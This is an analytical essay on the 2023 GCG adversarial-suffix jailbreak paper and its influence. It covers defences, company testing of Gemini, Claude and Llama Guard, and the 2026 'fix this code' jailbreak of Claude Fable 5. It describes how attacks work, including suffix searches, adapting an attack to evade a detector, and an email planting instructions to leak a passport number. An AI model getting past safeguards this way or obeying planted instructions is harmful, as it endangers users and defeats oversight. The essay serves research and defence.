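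Most of these results did not come from GCG. Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend other automatic methods. They also write that expert humans routinely outperform automated attacks. More than 500 people took part in a competition they ran, and together they succeeded in every scenario. On a selection of those scenarios, an automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 100% for the participants as a group. This comparison favours the humans, because one success among hundreds of people was enough. Against one of the 12 defences, however, a gradient-based attack succeeded 96% of the time, almost as often as the best alternative.

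A chatbot defence can withstand all the standard automated attacks and still fail when a skilled person spends an afternoon on it. With image classifiers, by contrast, a simple program could find adversarial examples better than any person, so withstanding the best programs was a demanding test.

Nasr and colleagues tested the worst case, in which attackers have plenty of computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the defence. Few people who misuse chatbots have these advantages. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, but the designers of these defences had mostly claimed much more than that.

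### Was the research worth doing?

Javier Rando, a security researcher, thinks much of this work had little value. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay on the Blogposts site of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, he argues that jailbreaking has become "a new sort of ImageNet competition". ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which research teams competed for years to gain fractions of a percentage point in accuracy. Rando accepts that the first jailbreak papers, including the one on GCG, taught researchers something new. He objects to later papers that exploit a known weakness slightly more often, for example by finding another fictional scenario for a role-play attack. He asks researchers to look for new kinds of vulnerability, or to break systems whose designers claim they are robust. He points out that people testing defences still use the original GCG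 instead of its improved successors, which he takes as evidence that small gains matter little.

The essay records three replies from colleagues:

- Researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help. Rando agrees, but thinks essays like his can still prompt people to reflect.
- Even minor papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this but would like those people to work on more promising problems where possible.
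- Chatbots are getting harder to jailbreak, so the field may be making progress. Rando agrees that they are more robust in practice. He attributes most of the improvement to companies surrounding their models with additional safeguards that outsiders cannot inspect, and notes that attackers have still broken every system in some way.

Faster-GCG partly supports his complaint, since its success rate was barely higher than the original's when both had the full budget. But its speed is still useful, because Nasr and colleagues complain that designers often test their defences with too little computation, and a search that takes 7 minutes instead of 49 makes thorough testing easier.

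*Claudini* provides better evidence for the second reply. Its AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 published attack methods and repeatedly wrote, tested and revised new search algorithms. One target was an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. The agent's best algorithm got dangerous weapons-related requests past this model 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published method. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning parts of existing methods. When the agent started with only GCG, its results on a related task were much worse. The small improvements that Rando criticises were evidently useful as components. However, a stronger attack doesn't necessarily help anyone understand why models are vulnerable, which is what he most wants.

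The same study gives some reason to revise the view that gradient attacks are unreliable. Another of the agent's algorithms succeeded every time against a large model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had beaten the same defence without gradients. The agent's task was fairly easy, since the attack only had to make the model output one fixed word. But an AI agent can now do much of the tuning that made these attacks laborious.

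### Why progress is hard to measure

In a separate paper, Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial research on language models is in a worse position than earlier research on image classifiers. Attacks on image classifiers aimed to produce a wrong label, and there was a clear limit on how far each pixel could change. This made it possible to compare attacks, and some defences came with a mathematical guarantee within the limit. Attacks on chatbots have no such clear goal or limit. "Harmful" has no formal definition, non-experts struggle to judge whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work, and a prompt can be any text. For instance, asking a chatbot to repeat a harmful passage produces harmful text but reveals nothing new about the chatbot's weaknesses.

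Evaluation is also difficult. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the one that grades them can earn a nearly perfect score while missing everything the grader misses. Companies update their chatbots without announcing it, so later researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that the old limits on pixel changes were artificial, and that researchers are finally studying the real problem. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They respond that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so even specifying which outputs to prevent is hard. They recommend that researchers seeking scientific understanding study narrow, well-defined problems, and that those who want to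 demonstrate a practical danger say so.

Following this advice would let researchers measure progress on a narrow problem, such as resisting suffixes of a fixed length, but a solution might do little for a chatbot whose users can type anything. The image research had the same limitation and still did not solve its narrow problem. Rando and colleagues reply that a field that can't solve the simple version is unlikely to solve the harder one.

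### GCG as the standard test

Rando's observation that researchers still rely on the original GCG remained true in 2026. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) used a GCG suffix as a ready-made tool for studying another question. In September, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) used GCG as a baseline for a new search method in *Breadth Beats Depth*. A month later, *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used GCG to represent attacks of its type. A common baseline makes studies easier to compare. A defence that standard GCG breaks is clearly weak, but GCG can fail for reasons other than a strong defence.

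A low success rate may only mean that the search went badly. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG on five older open models, and its success rate ranged from 94% on a Mistral model to 11% on one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But suffixes made on a Qwen model and on Llama 2 worked on about 20% of requests to the DeepSeek model, so GCG had missed attacks that existed, as older methods had in the June 2023 test. Xiao and colleagues found the same problem on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Standard GCG succeeded 43.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 78.7% when they spread the computation over many short searches instead of one long one.

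A defence may also block only the attack its designers had in mind. JBShield detects jailbreaks from patterns in a model's internal states, and its designers reported that in some settings GCG never succeeded against it. Derya and Sunar changed GCG's objective so that the search would also avoid the detector. On a small Llama 3 model, the adapted attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at best.

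Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that checks several layers of the model instead of single ones, and designed a new attack to defeat it. Their best attempt succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This is much better evidence for the defence than a failed run of standard GCG, although Derya and Sunar were testing their own design.

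## Did the paper change what the AI companies worked on?

The suffix paper clearly affected how Google tested Gemini, but there is much less evidence that it changed any company's priorities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all heard about the attack before the public did, and all later worked on defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, but they gave other reasons for their largest efforts.

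Some signs of influence are far better evidence than others. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. a public statement, which costs a company almost nothing
2. a patch that blocks the published examples
3. a citation in a company's research, which may only be a courtesy
4. a test of the company's own models against the attack
5. a safeguard built to stop the attack
6. a company document that gives the research as a reason for a decision.

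The table places each company on this scale.

| Company | Most significant evidence | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Listed the attack research among Zico Kolter's credentials when he joined its board in 2024 (close to 6) | He had many other credentials, and a board seat is not a research programme |
| Anthropic | Built filters in 2025 that it says mitigate GCG (between 4 and 5) | It built them to prevent help with weapons, and its main examples of jailbreaks were hand-written |
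| Google | Tried GCG in 2025 and used a similar search to attack Gemini (4) | It was studying prompt injection, and it dropped GCG early |
| Meta | Received the researchers' warning in 2023 (below 1) | GCG broke a safety model that Meta released five months later |

System cards, which companies publish alongside new models, or internal records could still reveal a stronger link.

### What the companies said and did in 2023

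Zou and colleagues gave the companies a few days' warning at most, according to Metz. He left Meta off his list of the companies they told, perhaps because his story was about commercial chatbots. Fast Company Middle East wrote that the companies had enough time to block the exact attacks in the paper, but not "to block adversarial attacks more generally".

Three of the companies responded through the press. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's interim head of policy, told Metz that the company was researching ways to stop such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". He also told WIRED, according to TechRadar's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT could be security nightmares*, that Anthropic was "experimenting with ways to strengthen base model guardrails". Hannah Wong of OpenAI said the company was "consistently working" on making its models more robust. Elijah Lawal of Google said Bard already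 had important guardrails "like the ones posited by this research". This description is odd because Zou and colleagues had not tested any defence.

These replies are weak evidence of influence. Wong and Lawal described work already under way, and none of the three announced a new project.

The companies blocked at least one published suffix. Willison got it to work on ChatGPT on the day of the release, but by the time TechRadar covered the story, a nearly identical string no longer worked there. In a talk that December, Kolter (2023) said he didn't think any company had stopped anything except the exact string in the press coverage. He suspected they had added a simple rule to catch that text, because so many people were trying it.

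A live demonstration at the start of the talk supports him. Kolter added a suffix to a request that GPT-3.5 normally refused, and the model answered on the first attempt, though he had warned the audience that the suffix worked only about half the time. The suffix appears to be one of those the July paper prints in full. It had been public for more than four months, and OpenAI had still not blocked it on that model. Kolter chose GPT-3.5 because GPT-4 was harder to attack.

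About two months earlier, Kolter had noticed that his team's attacks stopped working on ChatGPT for a while. The chatbot would start to answer, then break off and decline. He guessed that OpenAI had added a general defence, a second model that checked the replies, and then removed it because it got in the way of ordinary use.

The other change was at Anthropic, where Claude 1 had become much more resistant since July. Kolter believed that Anthropic had carried over a protection from Claude 2, though his team could still break Claude 1 with a little manual work. Claude 2 had already resisted nearly all of the suffixes in the July test, so Anthropic must have developed that protection before the paper came out. Anthropic may have extended it to Claude 1 in response to the paper, which reported that the suffixes worked on almost half of the requests to that model.

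Kolter did not blame the companies for doing so little. He thought it didn't matter much if a chatbot explained how to hot-wire a car, because the same information was on the internet, and that protecting chatbots was "probably not" worth it. He was more worried about prompt injection, where the victim is someone other than the person typing. In his view, then, a narrow patch was a reasonable response to the chatbot jailbreaks that had made the news.

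### OpenAI cited the attack and Google tried it

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI published *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a study of whether models become harder to attack when they reason for longer before answering. Its introduction cites the suffix paper as one of several examples of the jailbreaks that exist for all leading models.

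They tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models. In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker planted a message meant to make it answer "42". In another, it had to find an answer on a web page where an attacker had hidden instructions to output a particular word. On tasks like these, which have a clear right answer, the attacks usually succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. Extra reasoning helped less with harmful requests, because the attacker could often find a wording that OpenAI's rules did not clearly forbid.

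Zaremba and colleagues do not list GCG among their attacks. They used human testers, prompts filled with misleading examples, and a language model that kept revising its attacks. They also used "soft tokens", embeddings that an attacker tunes with gradients but that nobody can type into a chatbot.

The defence was not a response to suffixes in particular either. Zaremba and colleagues let the models reason for longer, which OpenAI was already doing to improve general performance, and did not train them against any attack. They cite agents that browse the web, send emails and write code as the reason for the study. Two of the researchers had worked on related attacks. Eric Wallace had led the 2019 study of automatically generated trigger strings, and Sam Toyer had run a prompt-injection competition. OpenAI therefore had people who knew this kind of attack well, independently of the suffix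 paper.

Google's researchers tried GCG. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacks its own models to find weaknesses. In a typical test, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the function that sends the message and includes the correct number.

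Shi and colleagues stopped using GCG because, in preliminary tests, it was less efficient than another search at producing instructions that worked across many conversations. Like GCG, the search they kept adds meaningless tokens to the end of the attacker's text. It tries tokens at random, without GCG's gradients, and keeps those that make the attack more likely to succeed. They describe the two methods as "similar in spirit". They also cite the suffix paper, along with older research on images, for the idea of training one attack on many examples so that it works on new ones.

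This is the clearest technical influence on any of the four companies, but it was only one part of Google's testing. Google also used three attack methods that do not come from GCG. Two of them used language models to write and revise instructions in ordinary language. One of these, adapted from a jailbreak method called Tree of Attacks, succeeded almost every time in nearly all of the tests on a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences. To train Gemini 2.5 to resist injection, Google mostly used the third method, which can turn a few successful attacks into thousands of varied ones.

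Shi and colleagues also say they needed automatic attacks because people, who had found the first successful injections against Gemini by hand, could not keep up with new versions. This practical reason would apply to any company that updates its models often. Google's researchers link the underlying weakness to research on adversarial examples from 2013 onwards. They cite papers from 2015 to 2022, all older than the suffix paper, for the view that training alone cannot fully solve the problem.

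Google's closest equivalent to Anthropic's filters was also influenced more by a different attack, PAIR, in which one chatbot attacks another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal state for signs of misuse. The researchers first generated some of their test jailbreaks with a method modelled on PAIR, then found that asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to write each jailbreak in a single attempt worked about as well. PAIR does not build on GCG, so the suffix paper influenced this work indirectly, if at all.

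The paper's effect on Meta is harder to judge. Meta could not recall the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded, so even a simple patch would have protected only new copies. In December 2023 it released a safety classifier, Llama Guard. Kolter's team ran GCG on it the same day and found a string that made it label anything as safe. Kolter acknowledged that Meta had not designed Llama Guard to withstand such attacks. But Meta had known about GCG since July and still did not make resistance to it a goal. Meta later worked on the wider problem by training a large model to resist prompt injection, though that does not show that the paper prompted the work.

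### Did Anthropic build a safeguard against suffixes?

In January 2025, Anthropic published its best-known defence against jailbreaks, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which puts two filters around a chatbot. One checks what the user writes. The other estimates, after each token of the chatbot's reply, how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate gets too high.

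Both filters are language models. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote sample requests and answers for these topics. The researchers varied the samples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. If a new danger emerges, Anthropic can change the list and generate new training data.

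Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of this system. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet but refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The participants spent over 3,000 hours on it by a conservative estimate from usage logs, and 4,720 hours by the central estimate. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six with about the same detail as an unprotected model.

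One report looked like a complete success at first, but a software error had let the chatbot write up to 128 more tokens after the filter issued a stop command.

The second version was more practical. Its filters, based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, dealt only with chemical weapons. In an automated test, the chatbot refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the filters, compared with 14% without them. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computation.

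Sharma and colleagues name GCG as one of the common attacks that the output filter mitigates. A suffix that gets the chatbot to agree does not by itself disguise the harmful answer, so the filter can still catch it. But their leading examples of the problem are "Do Anything Now" and "God-Mode", both written by hand. They say they did the work to meet Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for handling dangerous capabilities, and that their concern was people without expertise using a chatbot to make weapons. GCG was not the stated reason for building the filters.

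Anthropic also did not follow the 2023 paper's advice. Zou and colleagues were sceptical of filters because researchers had broken every such detector for adversarial images. They expected that an attacker could search for an input that fooled the filter and the chatbot together. They wanted researchers to consider "rigorous wholesale alternatives" to repairing models that are already capable of harm, whereas Anthropic's filters leave the underlying chatbot as capable as before. The results give some reason to think that Zou and colleagues were too pessimistic about filters, at least for a narrow subject. But the 3,000 hours of testing measured what people could do, and provide little evidence of how the filters would fare against a gradient search aimed at the whole system.

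### Two meanings of "universal"

Both papers have "universal" in their full titles, which makes the link between them look closer than it is.

| | Suffix paper, 2023 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker reuses | The same string of tokens | A strategy, whose wording can change |
| What it has to work on | Many requests, about many kinds of harm | The vast majority of requests in one subject, such as chemical weapons |
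| What counts as success | Any reasonable attempt to comply | Reliable, specific and highly detailed answers |

The four suffixes that together worked on 46.9% of requests to GPT-4 would not count as a universal jailbreak by Anthropic's definition, even if every answer had been excellent. The definition also doesn't require reusing a string, so someone who disguised each question differently could still meet it.

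Each definition suits its purpose. Zou and colleagues wanted to show that an attacker does not have to start again for every request. Sharma and colleagues were thinking about someone who is following a long technical process, needs correct answers at every step and cannot tell when the chatbot is wrong. Google's researchers use the word for a planted message that works on many users at once.

### A cheaper version of the filters

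Anthropic published an improved system in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that people could get past the older design by breaking up a forbidden request or by having the chatbot disguise its answer. The old output filter checked only the reply, so a disguised answer could look harmless. The new filter checks the reply together with the request. In tests with human attackers, the older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the new filter had two in 226,000, a little under half the rate.

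Reading both together took about 50% more computation, so Cunningham and colleagues then looked for savings. In the final system, a probe quickly checks every conversation using numbers that the chatbot has already computed, and only suspicious conversations go on to a check that needs more computation. This reduced computation by a factor of more than 40 compared with their first version of the new filter, not with the 2025 system. The final system flagged one in 2,000 conversations in ordinary traffic. Human attackers spent over 1,700 hours on the various systems. On the final one, they found no jailbreak that answered all eight target questions in the detail an unprotected model would give.

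An intermediate version had done less well, since experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it with a lot of effort and the help of automated tools. Automated attacks therefore still mattered to Anthropic's defences in 2026, but the weaknesses that led to the redesign were ones a person could exploit with a clever prompt.

Counting citations can also be misleading. In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues cite "Zou et al., 2023" as a source on probes. They probably mean another paper that Zou led that year, on how models represent concepts internally, but an automatic search for the name and year would count this as a citation of the suffix paper.

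### What else was driving this work?

The companies were already trying to stop jailbreaks in July 2023. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked outsiders to look for ways to misuse it. Metz reported that these testers got the model to suggest how to buy illegal guns online and to describe how to make dangerous substances from household items, and that OpenAI then added guardrails. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse role-play jailbreaks. Users kept finding new jailbreaks, so even before seeing an adversarial suffix, both companies had plenty of evidence that refusal training could fail.

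Governments were also putting pressure on the AI companies. The White House backed a testing event in May, and companies made voluntary commitments six days before the paper came out. The Center for AI Safety described the Frontier Model Forum and the attack in the same newsletter, but the forum was almost certainly not a response to the paper, since four large companies could hardly have set up a joint organisation within days of a warning.

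The best-supported explanation for Anthropic's filters is fear of weapons misuse. Sharma and colleagues give this reason, and it also explains the design. The filters focus on a few subjects where detailed help could do great harm, and the bounty required answers to a whole series of technical questions. A company that mainly wanted to stop adversarial suffixes would have had little reason to limit its defence to chemical weapons, since suffixes also work on requests for insults or help with fraud.

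In these studies, Google and OpenAI were mainly concerned about agents. This concern is partly connected to the suffix paper, since Zou and colleagues had raised it in July 2023 and Kolter spent much of his December talk on prompt injection. But the companies were building agents for their own commercial reasons, and a company that sells an assistant with access to people's email has an obvious reason to worry about malicious emails. Shi and colleagues modelled their tests on Google's internal experiments and on attacks that outsiders had reported against real products.

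The timing fits these explanations better than it fits a direct response. The OpenAI and Anthropic studies came out 18 months after the suffix paper, and Google's came out four months after that. The quickest reaction with good evidence behind it was a block on one string. The delay does not rule out a response, because research takes time and some of the work must have started much earlier than it was published.

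Stated motives are also limited evidence of the paper's influence. The suffix paper might have convinced someone at Anthropic that refusal training would never be enough, and that person might then have justified a new project by citing the danger of weapons, which the company had promised to address. Researchers also often cite famous papers that had no effect on their work. Without minutes, budgets or interviews, these cases are hard to tell apart.

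### Where the authors went

Research can also influence a company through the people it appoints. In August 2024, Kolter joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations on critical safety decisions for all of the company's projects. Announcing the appointment, OpenAI (2024) wrote that in 2023 his team had shown "the potential to bypass existing model safeguards through automated optimization techniques". It also described the research as a way of "automatically assessing the safety" of language models, a much gentler description than the newspapers had used.

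OpenAI came close to giving the paper as a reason for its decision, but it also mentioned Kolter's work on models with guaranteed robustness, his methods for building hard constraints into neural networks, his prizes, his industry experience and his position as head of Carnegie Mellon's machine-learning department. He might well have been a strong candidate without the suffix paper. The attack probably made him better known outside his field, and it showed that his expertise applied to OpenAI's own product.

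Kolter's role has since grown. In November 2025, the Associated Press profiled him as the head of OpenAI's safety committee (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel …*, 2025). He still chaired it in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, says the committee oversees safety and security across all of OpenAI. Kolter can therefore affect what OpenAI works on, but his position does not show that he has steered it towards defending against adversarial suffixes.

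When Kolter joined the board, he was also the chief technical adviser of Gray Swan, which he had co-founded. Gray Swan says the paper set off "a gold rush of research" on jailbreaks and defences. The company has an interest in that story, and it is describing research in general, without saying which AI companies changed their plans or how.

By October 2025, the two co-authors from Google DeepMind had moved to other companies, Carlini to Anthropic and Nasr to OpenAI. Each company gained an expert on adversarial attacks, but both men had that expertise before the suffix paper, as their part in the June 2023 test shows.

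Nasr, a co-author of the GCG paper, also connects it directly to Google's tests of Gemini, which included trying GCG on prompt injection. He and Christopher Choquette-Choo, another member of the June 2023 team, helped write the 2025 report on prompt injection.

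## How quickly did the attention fade?

News coverage of the suffix paper lasted about three weeks, but researchers were still using its search method in October 2026. It is much less clear how long the public stayed interested, or how often companies tested their models against the attack.

### From news to background

Schneier added the last link to his list of articles about the paper on 14 August 2023. That is only a rough sign of when the coverage ended, since a blogger may stop collecting links before newspapers stop writing. In early 2024, about six months after the first news reports, a reporter used the attack to help explain why chatbots' safeguards fail in a long Science News feature, *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* The feature describes the search in detail, covers the 2019 attack on GPT-2 and several proposed defences, and mentions in brackets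 that developers had already updated their chatbots against the published strings. One feature is not enough to show how steeply coverage fell.

Search data would not establish how long the public stayed interested in the paper. Google Trends, the usual source, shows a search term's popularity relative to its own peak, not how many people searched for it. Few people would have searched for the paper's title, and "GCG" has other meanings. People searching for "ChatGPT jailbreak" might have read about the suffixes, but they might also have wanted the latest role-play prompt, so a fall in those searches would be weak evidence that interest in this paper had faded.

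### Citations and company tests

Gray Swan says that other papers cited the work more than 400 times in less than a year, but it does not say which index it used or when it counted. An online catalogue of AI security research lists 890 citations in an entry added in April 2026, while an undated reading list shows only 112. Citation totals rarely fall, so the 112 must be either very old or from an index that misses many papers. None of these figures is broken down by year, so they cannot show whether citations have peaked.

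Even a yearly count of citations would need to be compared with the growth of the field. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers published more than 250,000 papers on large language models within two years of ChatGPT's launch, nearly 50,000 of them on safety. In a field growing that fast, a paper can gain more citations every year while a shrinking share of researchers cite it.

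Citations also measure more than interest in an idea. Chu and colleagues studied 31 sets of safety tests and found that citations rose with the standing of the most prominent author (a correlation of 0.73). Papers whose code ran as published also gathered citations faster than those with no available code. These results may not apply to the suffix paper, since it introduced an attack, but it too came with code and a ready-made set of harmful requests. Some researchers may have cited it only because they needed a convenient test.

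Research interest in jailbreaks was strong. Chu and colleagues' wider sample, drawn from four AI safety reading lists and covering papers up to November 2024, contains 258 papers on jailbreaks and 39 on prompt injection. Hand-written jailbreaks attracted plenty of this interest. TU Berlin's *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers* ranks papers from the leading security conferences by age-adjusted citations, and a study of "Do Anything Now" and similar prompts comes first. The ranking leaves out the suffix paper, which was a preprint, so it cannot show which of the two papers attracted more interest.

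The best evidence of lasting interest is that people still run the 2023 paper's attack, GCG. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* calls it "the most representative optimization-based jailbreak attack". In October 2026, the two researchers behind that study used GCG to test whether a model is easier to jailbreak when it answers from its middle layers, which saves computation, or from all of them. Jailbreaking was easier when the model used all its layers, especially for a model built from Llama 3. The other model they tested was built from Llama 2, which Meta released nine days before the suffix paper. GCG's continued use in research is little evidence of how much danger it poses to current commercial chatbots.

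Companies disclose too little about their testing to show a trend. In reports from 2025, Google described trying GCG on Gemini, and Anthropic named it among the attacks its filters mitigate, so company research still included the method two years after the paper. By 2026 Anthropic was describing its safeguards mainly by how long people had spent trying to break them. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its staff, the American and British governments and private organisations had attacked its newest model's safeguards for thousands of hours. It did not list their methods, which may have included searches for suffixes.

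### Why did reporters move on?

The simplest explanation is that a discovery is news only when it first comes out. Zou and colleagues released their paper, code and demonstrations on the same day, which left little to report later. Several more specific explanations are possible, but some don't fit the timing well.

One possible reason the attention faded is that the published strings stopped working. Readers could no longer repeat the demonstration at home, and the problem probably looked solved. But Information Age ran its article after the best-known suffix had stopped working on ChatGPT and Bard, so a blocked string did not rule out coverage. The attack itself also still worked, as Kolter showed in a live demonstration that December.

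Hand-written jailbreaks were also easier to make, since they needed no code or graphics processors, but that was already true in July, when newspapers covered the suffixes. Experts did not yet consider automatic search the weaker approach. Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Science News that automated attacks were "much more powerful than a human trying to guess" what a model would do. Nasr and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025, after hundreds of people outperformed their automatic search. That finding may help explain why later stories about jailbreaks featured human ingenuity, but it came two years too late to explain why the first wave of coverage ended.

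The timing also makes gibberish filters an unlikely explanation for the drop in attention. Goldstein and colleagues posted their test of a perplexity filter on 1 September 2023, more than two weeks after Schneier's last link. Zhu and colleagues responded with readable suffixes on 23 October, so people following the research had less than two months to believe that filtering had solved the problem.

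That September, Aounon Kumar, a computer scientist at Harvard, and colleagues proposed another defence, which came with a guarantee. It systematically deletes tokens from a prompt and checks what remains. If an attacker has added a suffix to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions will be the request alone, which the chatbot can recognise and refuse. However, checking every version of a long prompt takes a lot of time, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request itself. These limits made the defence unlikely to persuade reporters that the story was over.

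The lack of a victim better explains why the attention faded. Reporters often return to a security flaw when somebody exploits it, and a crime committed using a suffix would have given them a reason to. Such a crime would be hard to spot, because normally only the user and the company can see the prompt. As Science News pointed out, most attacks of this kind also require the user to provoke the chatbot deliberately, so they involve no outside hacker and nobody whose account has been robbed.

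Reporters may also have found a more worrying subject in prompt injection, which does have a victim. The Science News feature devotes several paragraphs to it and describes an experiment in which planted text made Bing's chatbot hide New York Times articles and try to convince the user that the newspaper was untrustworthy. Carlini had raised a related worry in a talk on 16 August 2023, about people giving these models more control. This explanation fits the early 2024 feature well, but one article is weak evidence about the press in general. Researchers had not shifted their attention in the same way, since jailbreak papers outnumbered those on prompt injection by more than six to one in Chu and colleagues' sample.

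### The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

A jailbreak became national news again in June 2026, with far greater consequences. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on computer security. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later, the US government restricted both because of a reported jailbreak of Fable.

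The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They gave Fable code with security flaws, some already public and others planted for the test. Fable refused to review the code for security issues, but when asked to "fix this code", it wrote the repairs, which meant finding the flaws first. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, took this account from Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. In her account, the attack was an ordinary request in plain English followed by human work, with no gradients, search program or suffix.

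That description comes from people who opposed the restriction. Anthropic gave a similar one, and Moussouris argued publicly that the controls would harm America's cyberdefence. But the officials quoted in the press objected to how lightly Anthropic took the report and did not offer a different account of the method. CyberScoop reported that another researcher had claimed to have jailbroken Fable. Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

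Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies had called by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The two sides disagree about what came next. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down and had provided no details of the threat.

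The order arrived at 5:21 that Friday afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak had exposed nothing special. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. About 100 security professionals signed a letter calling on the government to drop the controls. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. The two positions are partly compatible, since Anthropic was describing what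 the jailbreak had produced and the official was describing what the model could do without its safeguards.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Moussouris had predicted such a drawback, writing that any attempt at a fix "would only weaken the model for defense". DW reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including proactively looking for security risks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing.

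### Interest in jailbreaks and interest in the paper

After the dispute, Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It designed them for cyberattacks, so they fit the 2023 suffixes only loosely, but they show how different the two cases were.

| Criterion | Suffixes, 2023 | "Fix this code", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How far it takes the user beyond existing tools | Not far, since much of the information was already online | Not far, if weaker models could do the same |
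| How many kinds of harmful task it works for | Many, on the more vulnerable chatbots | Few |
| How little work it takes to use | Very little, once someone has a working suffix | One short request, then several steps by hand |
| How easily others can find it | Easily, since newspapers printed one | Easily, once it was in the news |

The 2023 attack was broader than the 2026 one, yet companies dealt with the publicity by blocking a string, while the 2026 attack led to a product being taken offline for nearly three weeks. The responses differed because of the model behind the safeguards. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability, and officials were afraid of what a more complete bypass might release. The Fable case also suggests that a jailbreak can stay in the news without a victim. Anthropic said that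 none of the jailbreaks reported to it had led to a harmful result, but a government order against a famous product was newsworthy anyway.

The suffix paper received very little of this interest. The articles by Kahn, Bove and Axios do not mention it. The precedent in Kahn's article came from Moussouris, who suggested protest T-shirts like the ones a cryptographer had printed with code in 1995 to oppose export controls on encryption.

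Willison, the programmer who had tried a suffix on ChatGPT in July 2023, still remembered the paper in June 2026. His page *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* includes four posts on the Fable case, all dated 13 to 16 June 2026. On 15 June he read that Carlini, who now worked for Anthropic, was due to meet the Commerce Department about the ban, and that perfect resistance to jailbreaks might be impossible. This made him wonder whether Anthropic had ever "successfully addressed the class of attacks" in the 2023 paper.

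Willison thought Anthropic's work on filters was relevant, and noted the company's claim that nobody had found a "universal jailbreak" for its new models. Anthropic defines "universal" more strictly than the 2023 paper does, so a suffix could work on many requests without counting as universal. The claim therefore only partly answers his question.

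## Would the same thing have happened without this paper?

Other researchers would probably have found a similar attack within about a year, and the companies would probably have built most of the same defences. It is less certain that the public would have heard about the problem in the same way. These are judgements, but there is good evidence about how close other researchers were to a similar attack in the summer of 2023.

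### What was missing before July 2023?

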